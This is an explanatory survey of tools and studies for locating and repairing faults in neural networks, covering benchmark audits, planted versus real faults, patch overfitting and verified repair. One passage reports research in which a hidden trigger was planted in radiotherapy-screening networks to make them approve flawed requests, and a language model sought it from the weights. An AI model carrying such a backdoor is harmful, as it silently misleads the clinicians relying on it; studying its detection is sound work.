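DeepLocalize detected a problem in 34 of 40 buggy programs and correctly located it in 21. Three checks built into Keras together detected 32 but located none. Detection is an easy test, since a tool that reported a bug in every program would have scored 40. Locating a fault is harder because an error in one place distorts values in others. In one program, the tool reported an error in layer 2 when the actual fault was a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001. DeepLocalize also misses faults that produce no abnormal values, such as too few training rounds.

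### From symptoms to suggested fixes

DeepDiagnosis uses a decision tree with 24 rules to suggest a change based on the symptom, the stage of training and the type of layer. For some symptoms, it first checks whether the training data lie between −1 and 1 and whether the weights in a layer vary too little or too much. It also calculates the ratio of the size of the weight gradients to the size of the weights. It treats a ratio well above 0.001 as a sign that the learning rate is too high, and one well below 0.001 as a sign that the rate is too low.

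One test program sorts inputs into two categories with a single output neuron that uses softmax. Softmax makes the outputs add up to 1, so a single output is always 1 and the network gives the same answer for every input. DeepDiagnosis detects a numerical error in the weight changes of layer 7, follows its decision rules for errors on the backward pass and recommends changing the activation function in layer 8, where the fault is. This takes 35 seconds. DeepLocalize finds the same symptom in about two seconds but does not suggest a repair.

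On 53 buggy programs, DeepDiagnosis noticed a problem in 46 and recommended a correct change in 28.

AutoTrainer, as described in *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023), trains the network and checks for five symptoms, including exploding gradients and neurons stuck at zero. When it finds one, it applies its built-in remedies in a fixed order until the symptom disappears. On the softmax program, it tried a different activation function in the hidden layers and an extra normalisation step, but stopped without fixing the problem after more than eight minutes.

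After applying a remedy, AutoTrainer continues training from the weights that the faulty settings produced instead of starting again. A recovery therefore does not show that the original setting caused the failure.

### Learning what faults look like

Cao and colleagues replaced the rules with classifiers trained on examples. They took 233 working programs and planted up to five faults in each copy by changing the loss function, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), activation functions, learning rate or number of training rounds. They counted a copy as faulty only if it performed significantly worse than the original over repeated training runs. This gave them 4,460 examples with known faults.

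DeepFD records 20 quantities while a program trains, such as the loss and how often it rises. It summarises each one with eight statistics, including the mean and variance, which gives 160 numbers. Three standard classifiers use these numbers to predict which of five types of fault are present, and DeepFD reports every type that at least one of them predicts. It then searches the program's code for the lines that control the settings it reported as faulty.

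One test program was meant to learn "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, but its accuracy was stuck at about 50%. DeepFD flagged the loss function, the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the activation functions, with line numbers. The first three are recorded faults in the program. After the developers made repairs based on this list, the network got every case right. AutoTrainer had found no problem in ten attempts.

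The classifiers were correct about 70% to 80% of the time on planted faults they had not seen. On 52 real programs, DeepFD correctly identified at least one fault type in 52% and a faulty line in 42%. UMLAUT, the best competitor, did so in 27% and 23%. DeepFD may have done worse on real faults because the planted ones were so extreme. For example, the planted learning rates were all either above 1 or below a billionth.

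### Checking the program without running it

*Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021) introduced Neuralint, a tool that converts a deep learning program into a graph of its layers and settings. It has 23 rules, which it applies to the graph until no more fit, and then it collects the problems they marked. One rule checks that each layer's output fits the next layer. Another checks that the starting weights are not all the same, since neurons that start out identical would receive identical updates and never learn different things.

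Neuralint can find a mismatch before training starts. But it can't use the values that arise during training, and it only accepts optimizers in a form that leaves the learning rate at its default, so it can't detect a badly chosen rate.

Morovati and colleagues aim for wider coverage with FL4Deep, which also examines the data and the components that deploy the finished network, then ranks the possible causes of a fault. In their own test on 100 buggy samples, it did better than DeepFD, AutoTrainer, DeepLocalize and UMLAUT on 83 of them.

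### An independent comparison

Nearly all of these figures come from the tools' own developers, who used different bugs and different definitions of success. *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested four tools on the same 33 faulty programs. The researchers planted a single wrong setting in each of 17 programs, which included classifiers of digits, photographs and news articles. The other 16 contained real faults and came from public collections, from which the researchers had discarded most candidates as unrealistic or impossible to reproduce.

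They measured *recall*, the share of a program's faults that a tool names, and *precision*, the share of the named faults that are correct. In the first column of figures, only the recorded fix counts as correct. In the next two, other fixes that work equally well also count. The run times are averages over the 24 programs that all four tools could handle.

| Tool | Recall, recorded fix | Recall, any working fix | Precision, any working fix | Run time |
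|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 278 s |
| Neuralint | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 7 s |
| UMLAUT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 46 s |
| DeepDiagnosis | about 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 33 s |

(The study's abstract gives DeepFD's precision as 0.37, which is the figure for the real faults alone.)

DeepFD has the highest recall. Its lead over UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis is statistically significant, but its lead over Neuralint is not. DeepFD also had an advantage because nine of the 16 real faults came from its developers' own collection, which had guided their choice of fault types. It also benefits from never specifying which layer has the wrong activation function. Without the five programs where this matters, its recall on recorded fixes falls from 0.33 to 0.20, about the same as Neuralint's and UMLAUT's.

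DeepDiagnosis came last, although it had beaten Neuralint and UMLAUT in the deepmufl study. The ranking evidently depends on which bugs are in the collection.

The scores also leave out many false alarms. UMLAUT recommended softmax for the last layer in 31 of the 33 programs, and DeepDiagnosis did so in 19 of the 28 it could handle. More than half of those programs already used softmax there. Humbatova and colleagues removed these messages before scoring, but a developer would still have to read them.

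UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis gave the same output in 20 repeated runs, and Neuralint involves no randomness. DeepFD trains each program 20 times to produce a single report. The study did not repeat this whole process, so DeepFD's output may be less stable than it looks. For the digit classifier, Cao and colleagues report that DeepFD correctly named the activation functions and the loss function. In the comparison, according to the outputs in the 2024 preprint *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, it named only the optimizer, which was not at fault.

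These run times are acceptable for small programs, but training a large model 20 times to debug it would be impractical. The tools that monitor training are also limited to networks built as a simple sequence of layers. All four crashed on a gaze-estimation program, which has a more complex structure and a custom loss function.

### More than one correct fix

To find alternative fixes, Humbatova and colleagues started from each faulty program and changed one setting at a time. They trained every variant ten times, kept those at least as accurate as the program they came from, and continued from the five best, for up to 48 hours. A variant counted as an alternative fix if it did at least as well as the recorded fix. They found alternative fixes for 22 of the 33 programs, often dozens per program.

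The collection used in the comparison lists the digit classifier's faults as the activation functions, the loss function and the learning rate, although the repair in *DeepLocalize* left the learning rate unchanged. The classifier had 13 alternatives to this list. When these also counted, recall for this program rose from 0.33 to 1 for Neuralint and from 0.67 to 1 for UMLAUT.

A higher recall does not always mean a better diagnosis. In one news classifier, the experimenters planted a wrong activation function. DeepFD instead reported the optimizer, the loss function and the number of training rounds, so its recall was 0 against the recorded fix. Its recall rose to 1 when alternative fixes also counted, because changing settings on its list restored the accuracy too. DeepFD had found where the program could be repaired, but not the planted fault.

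This way of scoring also favors long lists, because the study uses the best recall over all acceptable fixes. DeepFD can name only five types of fault, and it often names three or four. The preprint gives its full output for 13 planted faults, nine of which belong to those five types. DeepFD named three types on average for these nine programs, and its lists included the planted fault for four of them. Random lists of the same lengths would have included it for about five. The sample is small, and DeepFD did better on some real programs, but the study's comparison ranks the tools against each other without showing which beat chance.

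The tools might be more useful in combination. DeepFD, Neuralint and UMLAUT each identified four of the 13 planted faults and DeepDiagnosis identified three, but together they identified 11. A developer who ran all four would also have to deal with all their false alarms.

Developers can also skip the diagnosis and search for better settings automatically. *Repairing DNN Architecture* compared AutoTrainer with two such search methods, and Humbatova and colleagues note that trying random settings did quite well compared with them. Automatic search is practical only if training takes little compute, and it doesn't tell the developer what was wrong.

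### Language models as debuggers

The tools in the comparison can only report types of fault that their developers anticipated. None of them covers a wrong batch size (the number of examples in each training step), which was a recorded fault in four of the programs. A language model has no fixed list of fault types and can read the script together with its training log.

Testing whether a language model diagnoses a fault is difficult, because the answer may have been in its training data. *A study on Prompt Design, Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT* (2023), which used ChatGPT to repair deep learning programs, warns that this may be true of the benchmark cases. The same concern applies to the real faults above, since most come from public posts and code changes that include the solution. Planting new faults in unpublished programs would avoid this problem. Jahangirova's 2026 keynote, *Deep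 Learning Fault Localisation and Repair*, covered the role of language models and called for more rigorous evaluation in this field.

When Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed the small radiotherapy networks from their weights, it had a written protocol to compare them with. A training script has no such standard for its settings, but an agent that can run code could test a change it suggests by applying it, retraining several times and comparing the results with the original program's.

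## Testing localization with real and planted faults

To score a localization method, researchers need failures whose location is already known. When a trained classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody knows which weight, layer or training photograph is responsible, so nobody can check whether a method ranked the neurons correctly. A successful repair does not show where the fault was, because the same failure can often be repaired in several places. Researchers therefore collect faults that developers have already found and fixed, or plant faults themselves.

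Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s, partly to estimate how many real ones a program still contains. If they plant 100 bugs and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 real ones, the testers have probably found about 80% of the real bugs too, so about ten real ones remain. The estimate assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones, and anyone who judges a localization method by planted faults makes the same assumption.

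### Faults that developers found

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* sorts faults into 92 types under five headings: model structure, training, the shape and format of data, GPU use, and calls to the framework's functions. To collect the faults, researchers read 1,059 code changes, bug reports and Stack Overflow discussions, 149 of which concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 developers added 226 more examples. The researchers then surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault, and for 13 of these, at least half the developers had experienced such a fault.

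The interviews turned up 27 types of fault that the public documents did not contain. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, while the public documents contained no cases of missing data and one of wrong labels. Arrays of the wrong shape appeared 21 times in the documents and five times in the interviews. A developer can post the error message from mismatched arrays and get an answer, but strangers can't supply missing data. Collections gathered from public posts are therefore likely to contain few faults caused by missing data, such as the shortage of blurred dogs.

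Even publicly posted faults are hard to use because few can be reproduced. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) reviewed 3,073 bugs from GitHub and Stack Overflow and found that only about 3% were reproducible. Its defect4ML collection contains the 100 that remained.

Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, audited five such collections containing 490 faults in total. They set aside 185, including duplicates, general how-to questions and cases whose source had disappeared. They then checked whether the faulty program, its fix and its training data matched the original post or code change, and whether the data were realistic.

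| Collection | Faults checked | Program matches | Fix matches | Data match | Data realistic | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 22 | 2 |
| defect4ML | 68 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 50 | 114 | 102 | 23 | 1 |
| Total | 305 | 161 | 222 | 219 | 130 | 47 |

Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four conditions. Some of the mismatches are large. In one Stack Overflow post, a network returned zero whenever the right answer was negative, and the post listed some of the expected values as examples. The version in the DeepLocalize collection uses those values, arranged into eight columns, as its training data. In another post, a digit classifier had 10% accuracy because of what was probably a typo, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The fix in the DeepFD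 collection also changes two activation functions and the batch size, which nobody in the discussion had suggested.

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the realistic faults. SFData contains only faults in which an array has the wrong shape, and the content of the data hardly matters for these, so they dropped the two data conditions there and had 90 candidates. They ran each faulty and fixed program 20 times and reproduced 49 faults, 46 of them stably. SFData supplied 29 of the stable faults, and the other four collections together supplied 17. Shape faults usually stop the program with an error message, so there is no trained network whose neurons a method could rank.

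These counts weaken the debugging tools' results, especially DeepFD's score on real programs, because only two of the 36 faults checked in its collection met all the conditions. Jahangirova and colleagues warn that developers who build both a tool and its test cases may unconsciously choose faults and fixes that suit the tool. They also argue that filling the gaps in a vague post is not very different from planting a fault by hand.

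### Planting a fault in the training program

In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 kinds of change from three studies of real faults, including the taxonomy, and implemented 24 of them in a tool. The tool can mislabel or delete part of the training data, lower the learning rate, replace the loss function or remove an activation function. When a change has an adjustable setting, such as the share of data to delete, the tool searches for values that affect the network detectably without ruining it.

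Training is random, so one bad result doesn't prove that a mutant is worse. DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares their accuracies. It counts the mutant as detected if the difference is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation. For example, if the original averages 90% and the mutant 89%, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the mutant counts as detected.

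DeepCrime leaves out faults that crash the program, and each of its mutants contains a single change. According to Jahangirova and colleagues, 38% of real faults combine several changes. Even if DeepCrime could make several changes at once, it could reproduce only 62 of the 305 faults in the audit (20%). The share rises to 43% without SFData and TFBugs2018, whose faults DeepCrime was not designed to handle.

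A more basic limitation is that the experimenter knows which line of the training script is wrong, but not where its effects lie in the trained network. A wrong loss function influences every weight, so there is no particular neuron that a method should rank first. Such mutants can test tools that search the training program, but they can't show whether a ranking of neurons is correct.

### Planting a fault in the weights

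*DeepMutation* (2018) also proposed changing the trained network directly. Later tools add noise to weights, silence neurons or swap them. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, and avoiding retraining made this approach 60 to 150 times faster in two comparisons. Arachne's near-perfect ranking of a single altered weight came from a test of this type. However, the fault did not come from training, and the other weights never adjusted to it.

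*DeepMutation* did not establish how closely planted faults resemble those people make. Ahmed and colleagues measured this by training every version five times and calculating, for each input, how often the faulty version failed where the correct one succeeded.

| Input | Mutant fails | Real bug fails | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
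| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

In this made-up example, the similarity is 1.0 / 2.4, or 0.42. A value of 1 would mean that both fail on the same inputs equally often. The typical value was only 0.15 to 0.25 for mutants made before training, depending on the kind of change, and below 0.20 for those made afterwards. Both methods were worst at imitating faults in the training data, the type that the interviews had revealed.

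### Teaching a network a known flaw

Nusrat and Nusrat took a third approach with their networks for screening radiotherapy requests, planting each flaw through the training data. The network learns the flaw as it would learn a natural one, and the experimenters know where it came from and which rule it breaks. They trained 18 flawed networks, three for each of six flaws. In four of the six, one rule applied in the training data only when another did. In the fifth, the training labels followed an outdated threshold for the spinal cord dose, which was off by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The sixth was a hidden trigger that made the network approve certain requests with a missing structure.

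This method gives less control than changing weights. Nusrat and Nusrat intended the trigger to work for a narrow range of tumour volumes, but in one network it worked almost only when no part of the jaw lay inside the treated volume. The method also requires an exact standard of correct behaviour, which a photograph classifier does not have.

### Language models that read the weights

The next table breaks down the 16 flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 found in these 18 networks and compares the result with two simpler methods. The first is a statistic chosen for each type of flaw, such as how weak the first layer's weights are on the inputs that a rule needs. In the second, the language model sent each network up to 150 requests without seeing its weights.

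| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found by a statistic | Found by 150 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden in training | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Outdated threshold | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The language model found nearly the same flaws as the statistics without being told which types of flaw had been planted. Nusrat and Nusrat chose the statistics knowing which types they had planted. Running the networks on about 400,000 requests and checking their answers against the protocol separated every flawed network from every healthy one in under a second. Where such a protocol exists, reading the weights is therefore mainly useful for repair.

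The repairs removed the failure completely in all 16 networks, and 14 of them broke no correct decision among about 420,000. Further training repaired those networks and the two whose triggers the language model had missed, but it broke a median of three correct decisions. The language model's repairs had the advantage that most were small enough for a person to check by hand, but some used weights as large as 20 million. Two of the three repairs of the jaw-dose rule failed when the network ran in a common 16-bit number format, and every request then went to automated planning.

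The location of the repair depended on the flaw. For the outdated threshold, the language model repaired the error where it occurred, by adjusting the constants of the neurons that computed the threshold. For the jaw-dose rule, it built a new detector. Across four earlier pilot networks, that detector occupied a total of 12 neurons, 11 of which had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. These neurons were convenient because the network barely used them, but they had not caused the failure.

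Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, used networks with 1,218 weights that play a repeated game. In each round, the network and its opponent each choose one of two actions, and the network has to adapt to an opponent of unknown type. The best possible score can be calculated exactly. Crayton planted a fault by changing two output weights so that the network chose the wrong action in one situation, then gave the weights to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model. DeepSeek had to correct the weights and name the shortest series of opponent moves after which the network chose the wrong action.

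The model repaired the network in four of 18 attempts and diagnosed the fault correctly in five, but did both in only two, so three correct diagnoses led to no repair. Crayton also writes that no attempt repaired a network it had misdiagnosed, which is hard to reconcile with the two repairs made without a correct diagnosis, unless those attempts gave no diagnosis. The model had more trouble working out which weights to change, and to what values, than understanding the network. In a separate task, it recovered the complete strategy from the weights in 62 of 66 attempts.

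The typical patch changed one weight, although the planted fault involved two. The instructions had described the fault as a change "in one output". When Crayton removed that number, the typical patch changed two weights, but only two of 18 attempts succeeded. All four original successes changed a single weight and reached a different strategy that was just as good. A scoring rule that compared patches with the planted change would have rejected all four.

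In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a copy of a full-size language model, Qwen3.5 27B, by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix in layer 30 of 64 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal variation. The copy then solved no mathematics problems. The undamaged model could read the copy's weights, run code and test its changes to the copy, but could not use gradients or see the original weights. The researchers told it only that some values were corrupted.

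The model first changed the earliest layers, which failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in any other. The model capped all weights above 15 times the typical size in that matrix and in 19 others from the first 11 layers.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
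| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Copy after the model's whole repair | 33.0% |
| Copy with only the layer 30 matrix capped | 55.0% |

The 19 extra changes, most of them left over from the first wrong guess, lowered accuracy by 22 points. The cap reduced the largest weight in the damaged rows from 10.1 to 0.108, close to the original maximum of 0.071, but the values there were still noise, uncorrelated with the originals. The repair was in the right place and recovered most of the accuracy, so the network could evidently work without what the eight rows had originally stored once the noise was small.

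This fault was also unusually easy to spot. Fan and colleagues chose the noise strength because weaker noise did not break the model, and a short script that sorted the matrices by the same ratio would have ranked the damaged one first. Even so, smaller models in the family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, failed to repair their own damaged copies.

### How well planted faults stand in for natural ones

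Two of these studies also included failures that nobody had planted, and the language models did worse on them. Nusrat and Nusrat's four pilot networks ignored the jaw-dose rule, as planned, but also wrongly approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the planted flaw in all four networks but never the unplanned one. Another pilot network had no planted flaw but made 2,742 scattered errors on the test requests. The language model correctly reported that the network broke the protocol, but the region it described covered only 7% of the errors, and its repair corrected 720 of the 2,742.

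Fan and colleagues also asked the undamaged 27B model to improve itself. The model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. In the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its changes five times. Its best change raised accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points, but it did so by adding 0.5 to the same type of constant in every layer of one kind, so it did not locate the failure in any particular part of the model.

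Planted faults can be harder to repair than real ones. *Repairing DNN Architecture* found that automatic repair tools did better on real faults from Stack Overflow than on planted ones, which were in larger networks trained on more data. Difficulty depends on network size and how concentrated the fault is, as well as on whether the fault is real or planted.

Success on planted faults is good evidence of success only on natural faults with similar properties, such as memory corruption confined to one matrix or a rule that a small network never learned. It is much weaker evidence for errors that come from many weights acting together, which is how Sohn and colleagues describe ordinary misclassifications. Failure on planted faults is more informative. If a method cannot find two altered weights among 1,218 when a fault is known to exist, there is little reason to trust its ranking on a large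 network where nobody knows whether there is one.

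## Whether repairs hold for failures not yet observed

Researchers test repairs on planted or natural failures, which are only a sample of those a network will produce. A repair can correct every failure in the sample without preventing others, or it can break answers that nobody checked.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Programmers call it patch overfitting when a repair passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. In the median program, only two of the six tests, (2, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 5), run the faulty line 7. Replacing that line with m = (c + 1)/2 gives the correct medians, 2 and 3, so the program passes all six tests. But on (4, 1, 9) it prints 5 instead of 4.

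*ComPass* (2026), which introduces a method for judging patches, calls a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. A plausible patch is correct if it also behaves like the developer's intended fix, and overfitting if it does not. *ComPass* reports that Zichao Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most plausible patches from repair tools were wrong, so developers have to inspect them by hand. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for automatically flagging overfitting patches. They argue that earlier evaluations often used a different mix of correct and wrong patches from the one repair tools produce in normal use.

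A repaired network can overfit in the same way. The extreme case is the lookup table that stored 100 foggy digits and helped with no others. There is no developer's fix to compare a repaired network with, so researchers estimate overfitting by running the network on a held-out set. Overfitting is usually partial, and a repair may correct most of the failures it was given but fewer of the new ones.

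### Arachne on errors it had not seen

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne by splitting each test set in half. They used one half to repair the network and counted the errors corrected in the other. They did this separately for each of the 30 most frequent confusions (one category mistaken for another) in each of three networks. The table shows the most frequent confusion for each network.

| Network | Confusion | Errors corrected in the repair half | Errors corrected in the held-out half |
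|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cat taken for dog | 86 (83%) | 74 (71%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | shirt taken for T-shirt | 49 (75%) | 38 (59%) |
| Traffic signs | 100 km/h limit taken for 120 km/h | 9 (53%) | 8 (47%) |

Arachne's repairs clearly generalised beyond the images used to make them. For the ten most frequent confusions in CIFAR-10, the repair rate on the held-out half of the images averaged 88% of the rate on the half used for repair. For Fashion-MNIST, the figure was 76%. Over all 30 confusions, the averages were 79% and 71%. They exclude confusions that Arachne could not repair at all, three for Fashion-MNIST and none for CIFAR-10. The traffic sign results were erratic because the ten most frequent confusions each had only about 11 to 17 errors in each half. One repair added errors of the kind it was meant to remove, one in the repair half and two in the held-out half.

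Both halves came from the same collection, so the held-out errors were on new photographs similar to those used for the repair. The experiment does not show whether the repair would also help with cats photographed in the dark.

Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with Apricot, which repairs a network by retraining it. Apricot trains several copies of the network on different parts of the training set. It then moves the network's weights towards those of copies that classify a failing input correctly and away from those of copies that don't, and continues training. On the three most frequent confusions of each of five image classifiers, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the unseen errors and Apricot 10.2%. Apricot also took 9 to 86 times as long as Arachne on the most frequent confusion.

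The comparison put Apricot at a disadvantage. To save time, the experimenters cut its additional training from 20 passes through the data to five, stopped it when it made no progress, and ran it once per confusion, compared with 30 runs for Arachne. They also adapted it to target single confusions, although its developers had designed it to raise general accuracy. Apricot changed nothing in two of the five networks, which lowered its average. In a third, when targeting the most frequent confusion, it raised test accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, whereas Arachne lowered it to 74.4%.

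When You et al. later ran both methods on errors of all kinds, Apricot did much better. On MNIST it corrected over 70% of the test errors, compared with Arachne's 12.7%. It took almost 14 hours, though, while Arachne took just over a minute. On ImageNet, Apricot lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

### A corrected cause or a moved boundary

The repair that improved accuracy on unseen cats also reduced accuracy on dogs. With α at 10, which puts heavy weight on repair, accuracy on held-out cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α at 1, accuracy rose by only 5.7 points on cats and fell by 3.8 on dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, heavy weight on repair raised accuracy on shirts by 18.8 points and lowered it on T-shirts by 24.4.

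The held-out half of CIFAR-10 contains about 500 cats, so a gain of 40 points means that about 200 more cats were classified correctly. Arachne corrected only 74 cats that the network had misclassified as dogs, so most of the others must have been misclassified as something else, such as frogs. The network had apparently become more likely to answer "cat" in general.

Adding a constant to the network's score for "cat" would have a similar effect. Because every image would get the same increase, it would correct unseen cats about as often as seen ones, but it would also misclassify dogs whose "dog" score had been only slightly higher than their "cat" score. Correcting unseen errors of the same kind therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has become better at telling cats from dogs. The two categories together gained about 15 correct answers out of 1,000, which suggests that Arachne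 mostly moved the boundary between them.

A better test would subtract each image's "dog" score from its "cat" score, then measure how often a randomly chosen cat image has a larger difference than a randomly chosen dog image, before and after the repair. This frequency would rise if the network had learned to distinguish the animals better, but would not change if the repair had only added a constant to one score. Sohn and colleagues report no such measure.

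A developer may still want a moved boundary if one error is worse than the other, as when a network mistakes stop signs for speed limits. Sohn and colleagues also applied Arachne to a portrait classifier trained on data in which only about 22% of the portraits showed women. Before the repair, it misclassified 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. Afterward, it misclassified 11.5% of women and 5.6% of men. The gap narrowed mainly because results for men got worse. In a collection with the same proportions of women and men as the training data, about six more men would be misclassified for each additional woman classified correctly.

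Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023), in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, examined which predictions Arachne changes. They used it to repair the three most frequent confusions in each of three classifiers. Arachne tended not to correct errors where the network had been confident in the wrong category. The correct predictions it broke were mostly ones where the network had spread its probability over several categories. A small shift of the decision boundary would produce this pattern, because it changes only predictions that were already close, but other small changes to the weights could too.

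Ishimoto and colleagues then trained simple models to predict these changes from four measures of the network's uncertainty and error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.931 at predicting which correct answers would break and 0.768 at predicting which errors Arachne would correct. A developer could use such predictions to decide whether to attempt a repair, but the scores come from samples with equal numbers of broken and unbroken answers. If only 1% of correct answers break, about 5% of the warnings would be right at the reported error rates. Two of the four measures also require the correct answer, which is unavailable for new, unlabelled inputs. The researchers repaired and evaluated each network on the same images, so their results describe errors that Arachne had seen.

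Some errors that remain after a repair may not be clear errors. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne on a network that classified the sentiment of tweets about airlines and often mislabelled negative tweets as neutral. Arachne mainly corrected tweets whose human labellers had been confident, and failed on those whose labellers had been unsure.

### Localized repair against fine-tuning

A developer who already has labelled failures could continue training on them without locating the fault. A study by You and colleagues provides the broadest comparison. They kept the test images separate from the images used for repair, because some earlier studies had used test images for both. They note that practitioners interviewed for another study had little confidence in results from such inconsistent experiments.

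| What the method changes | Average share of test errors corrected | Average share of test images newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network, through training | 14.8% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons or weights | 7.3% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 6.0% | 0.94% |

Retraining or fine-tuning the whole network corrected about twice as many errors as changing selected neurons or weights, and broke only slightly more answers that had been correct. Of 63 combinations of method and dataset, 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 used methods that train the whole network.

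Changing fewer weights did not reliably reduce damage. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes the network on images altered to resemble the failures, newly misclassified 0.48% of test images on average, the same as Arachne. I-REPAIR, which selects influential weights and trains only those, newly misclassified 4.05%. Such damage results from how drastically a method alters the network, according to You and colleagues. Localized repair was not always faster. On CIFAR-10, Arachne took 19 minutes, while FSGMix, which like DeepRepair fine-tunes on altered images, took 13.

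These experiments covered errors of all kinds, whereas Arachne and RepTran target groups of related errors. On such groups the two approaches perform more similarly, and RepTran's held-out results were close to those of a fine-tuned PRoViT variant. The RepTran paper also compared RepTran with the Arachne variant that selects the same number of weights, and with the PRoViT variant that trains for one round and then solves for the remaining corrections. It counted the test images that only one method repaired in all five of its runs, and those that only one method broke in all five.

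| Method | Images that only this method repaired | Images that only this method broke |
|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 5 | 137 |
| Arachne variant | 5 | 81 |
| PRoViT, training then solving | 31 | 525 |

*RepTran* concludes that changing a small set of weights is far more conservative, but the same PRoViT variant had a break rate 20% lower than RepTran's on average. The two results may be compatible because RepTran's search is random. If it breaks different images in each run, few will be broken in all five runs, while a more repeatable method breaks the same images every time. Each developer runs a repair only once, so the ordinary break rate is more useful.

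Fine-tuning also depends on having examples of the failure. It repaired all the flawed radiotherapy networks using 200,000 correctly labelled requests, including the kind left out of the original training. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that including this kind in effect revealed where the flaw lay, information that Claude Opus 5.5 did not have.

### Verifying, repairing and verifying again

Some requirements apply to every input in a region, and a developer can then search for unseen failures systematically. *Counterexample-guided repair* does this in a loop:

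1. A verifier searches the region for a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the requirement. If none exists, it proves so and the loop ends.
2. The method adds the counterexample to a list and changes the weights until the network meets the requirement on every input in the list, while keeping its other behaviour as close as possible to what it was.
3. The verifier examines the changed network from the beginning.

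Old counterexamples stay on the list so that a later repair does not reintroduce those failures. The verifier has to search the whole region again in every round, because changing the weights can cause failures on inputs the network previously handled correctly.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, tested the loop on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks also served as test cases for CARE and the provable repair tools. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, including "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not do anything. A safety rule requires that "clear of conflict" not be the least recommended instruction when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or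 less, while the pilot's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more.

The repair step trained the network with a penalty for breaking the rule on the listed counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that looked for the worst violation in the region with one that stopped at the first violation it found. For the network labelled 3,9, the loop did not finish within the three-hour limit with the first verifier, but with the second it ended with a proof that the network obeyed the rule throughout the region. The repaired network gave the same instruction as the original at 97.5% of the points on a large grid of situations.

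Across all 34 ACAS Xu cases, the loop succeeded every time with the verifier that stopped early and 82.5% of the time with the other verifier. The typical repaired network agreed with the original network on 99.6% of the grid. Agreement is an imperfect measure of damage, since some of the original network's answers may have been wrong.

Within the region, the proof covers failures that nobody has observed, which no held-out set can do. But it covers only one rule and one instruction at a time, and whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a whole sequence of instructions and on how the pilots respond. The proof in the digit experiments is even narrower, covering only small changes to particular images.

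### When the loop ends

A loop that keeps finding counterexamples may be making progress, or it may never finish. Boetius and colleagues show how the second can happen with a model that has one weight, θ, and outputs θ − x. The requirement is that the output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies the list. Any θ of at least 1 meets the requirement. Suppose the verifier stops at the first counterexample and happens to return these:

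| Round | θ | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.333 |

The counterexamples approach 0.5 and the repairs move θ along with them, so the loop never ends and θ never gets near 1. A verifier that searched for the worst violation would return x = 1 in the first round. The repair would then set θ to 1, and the second check would prove that the requirement holds.

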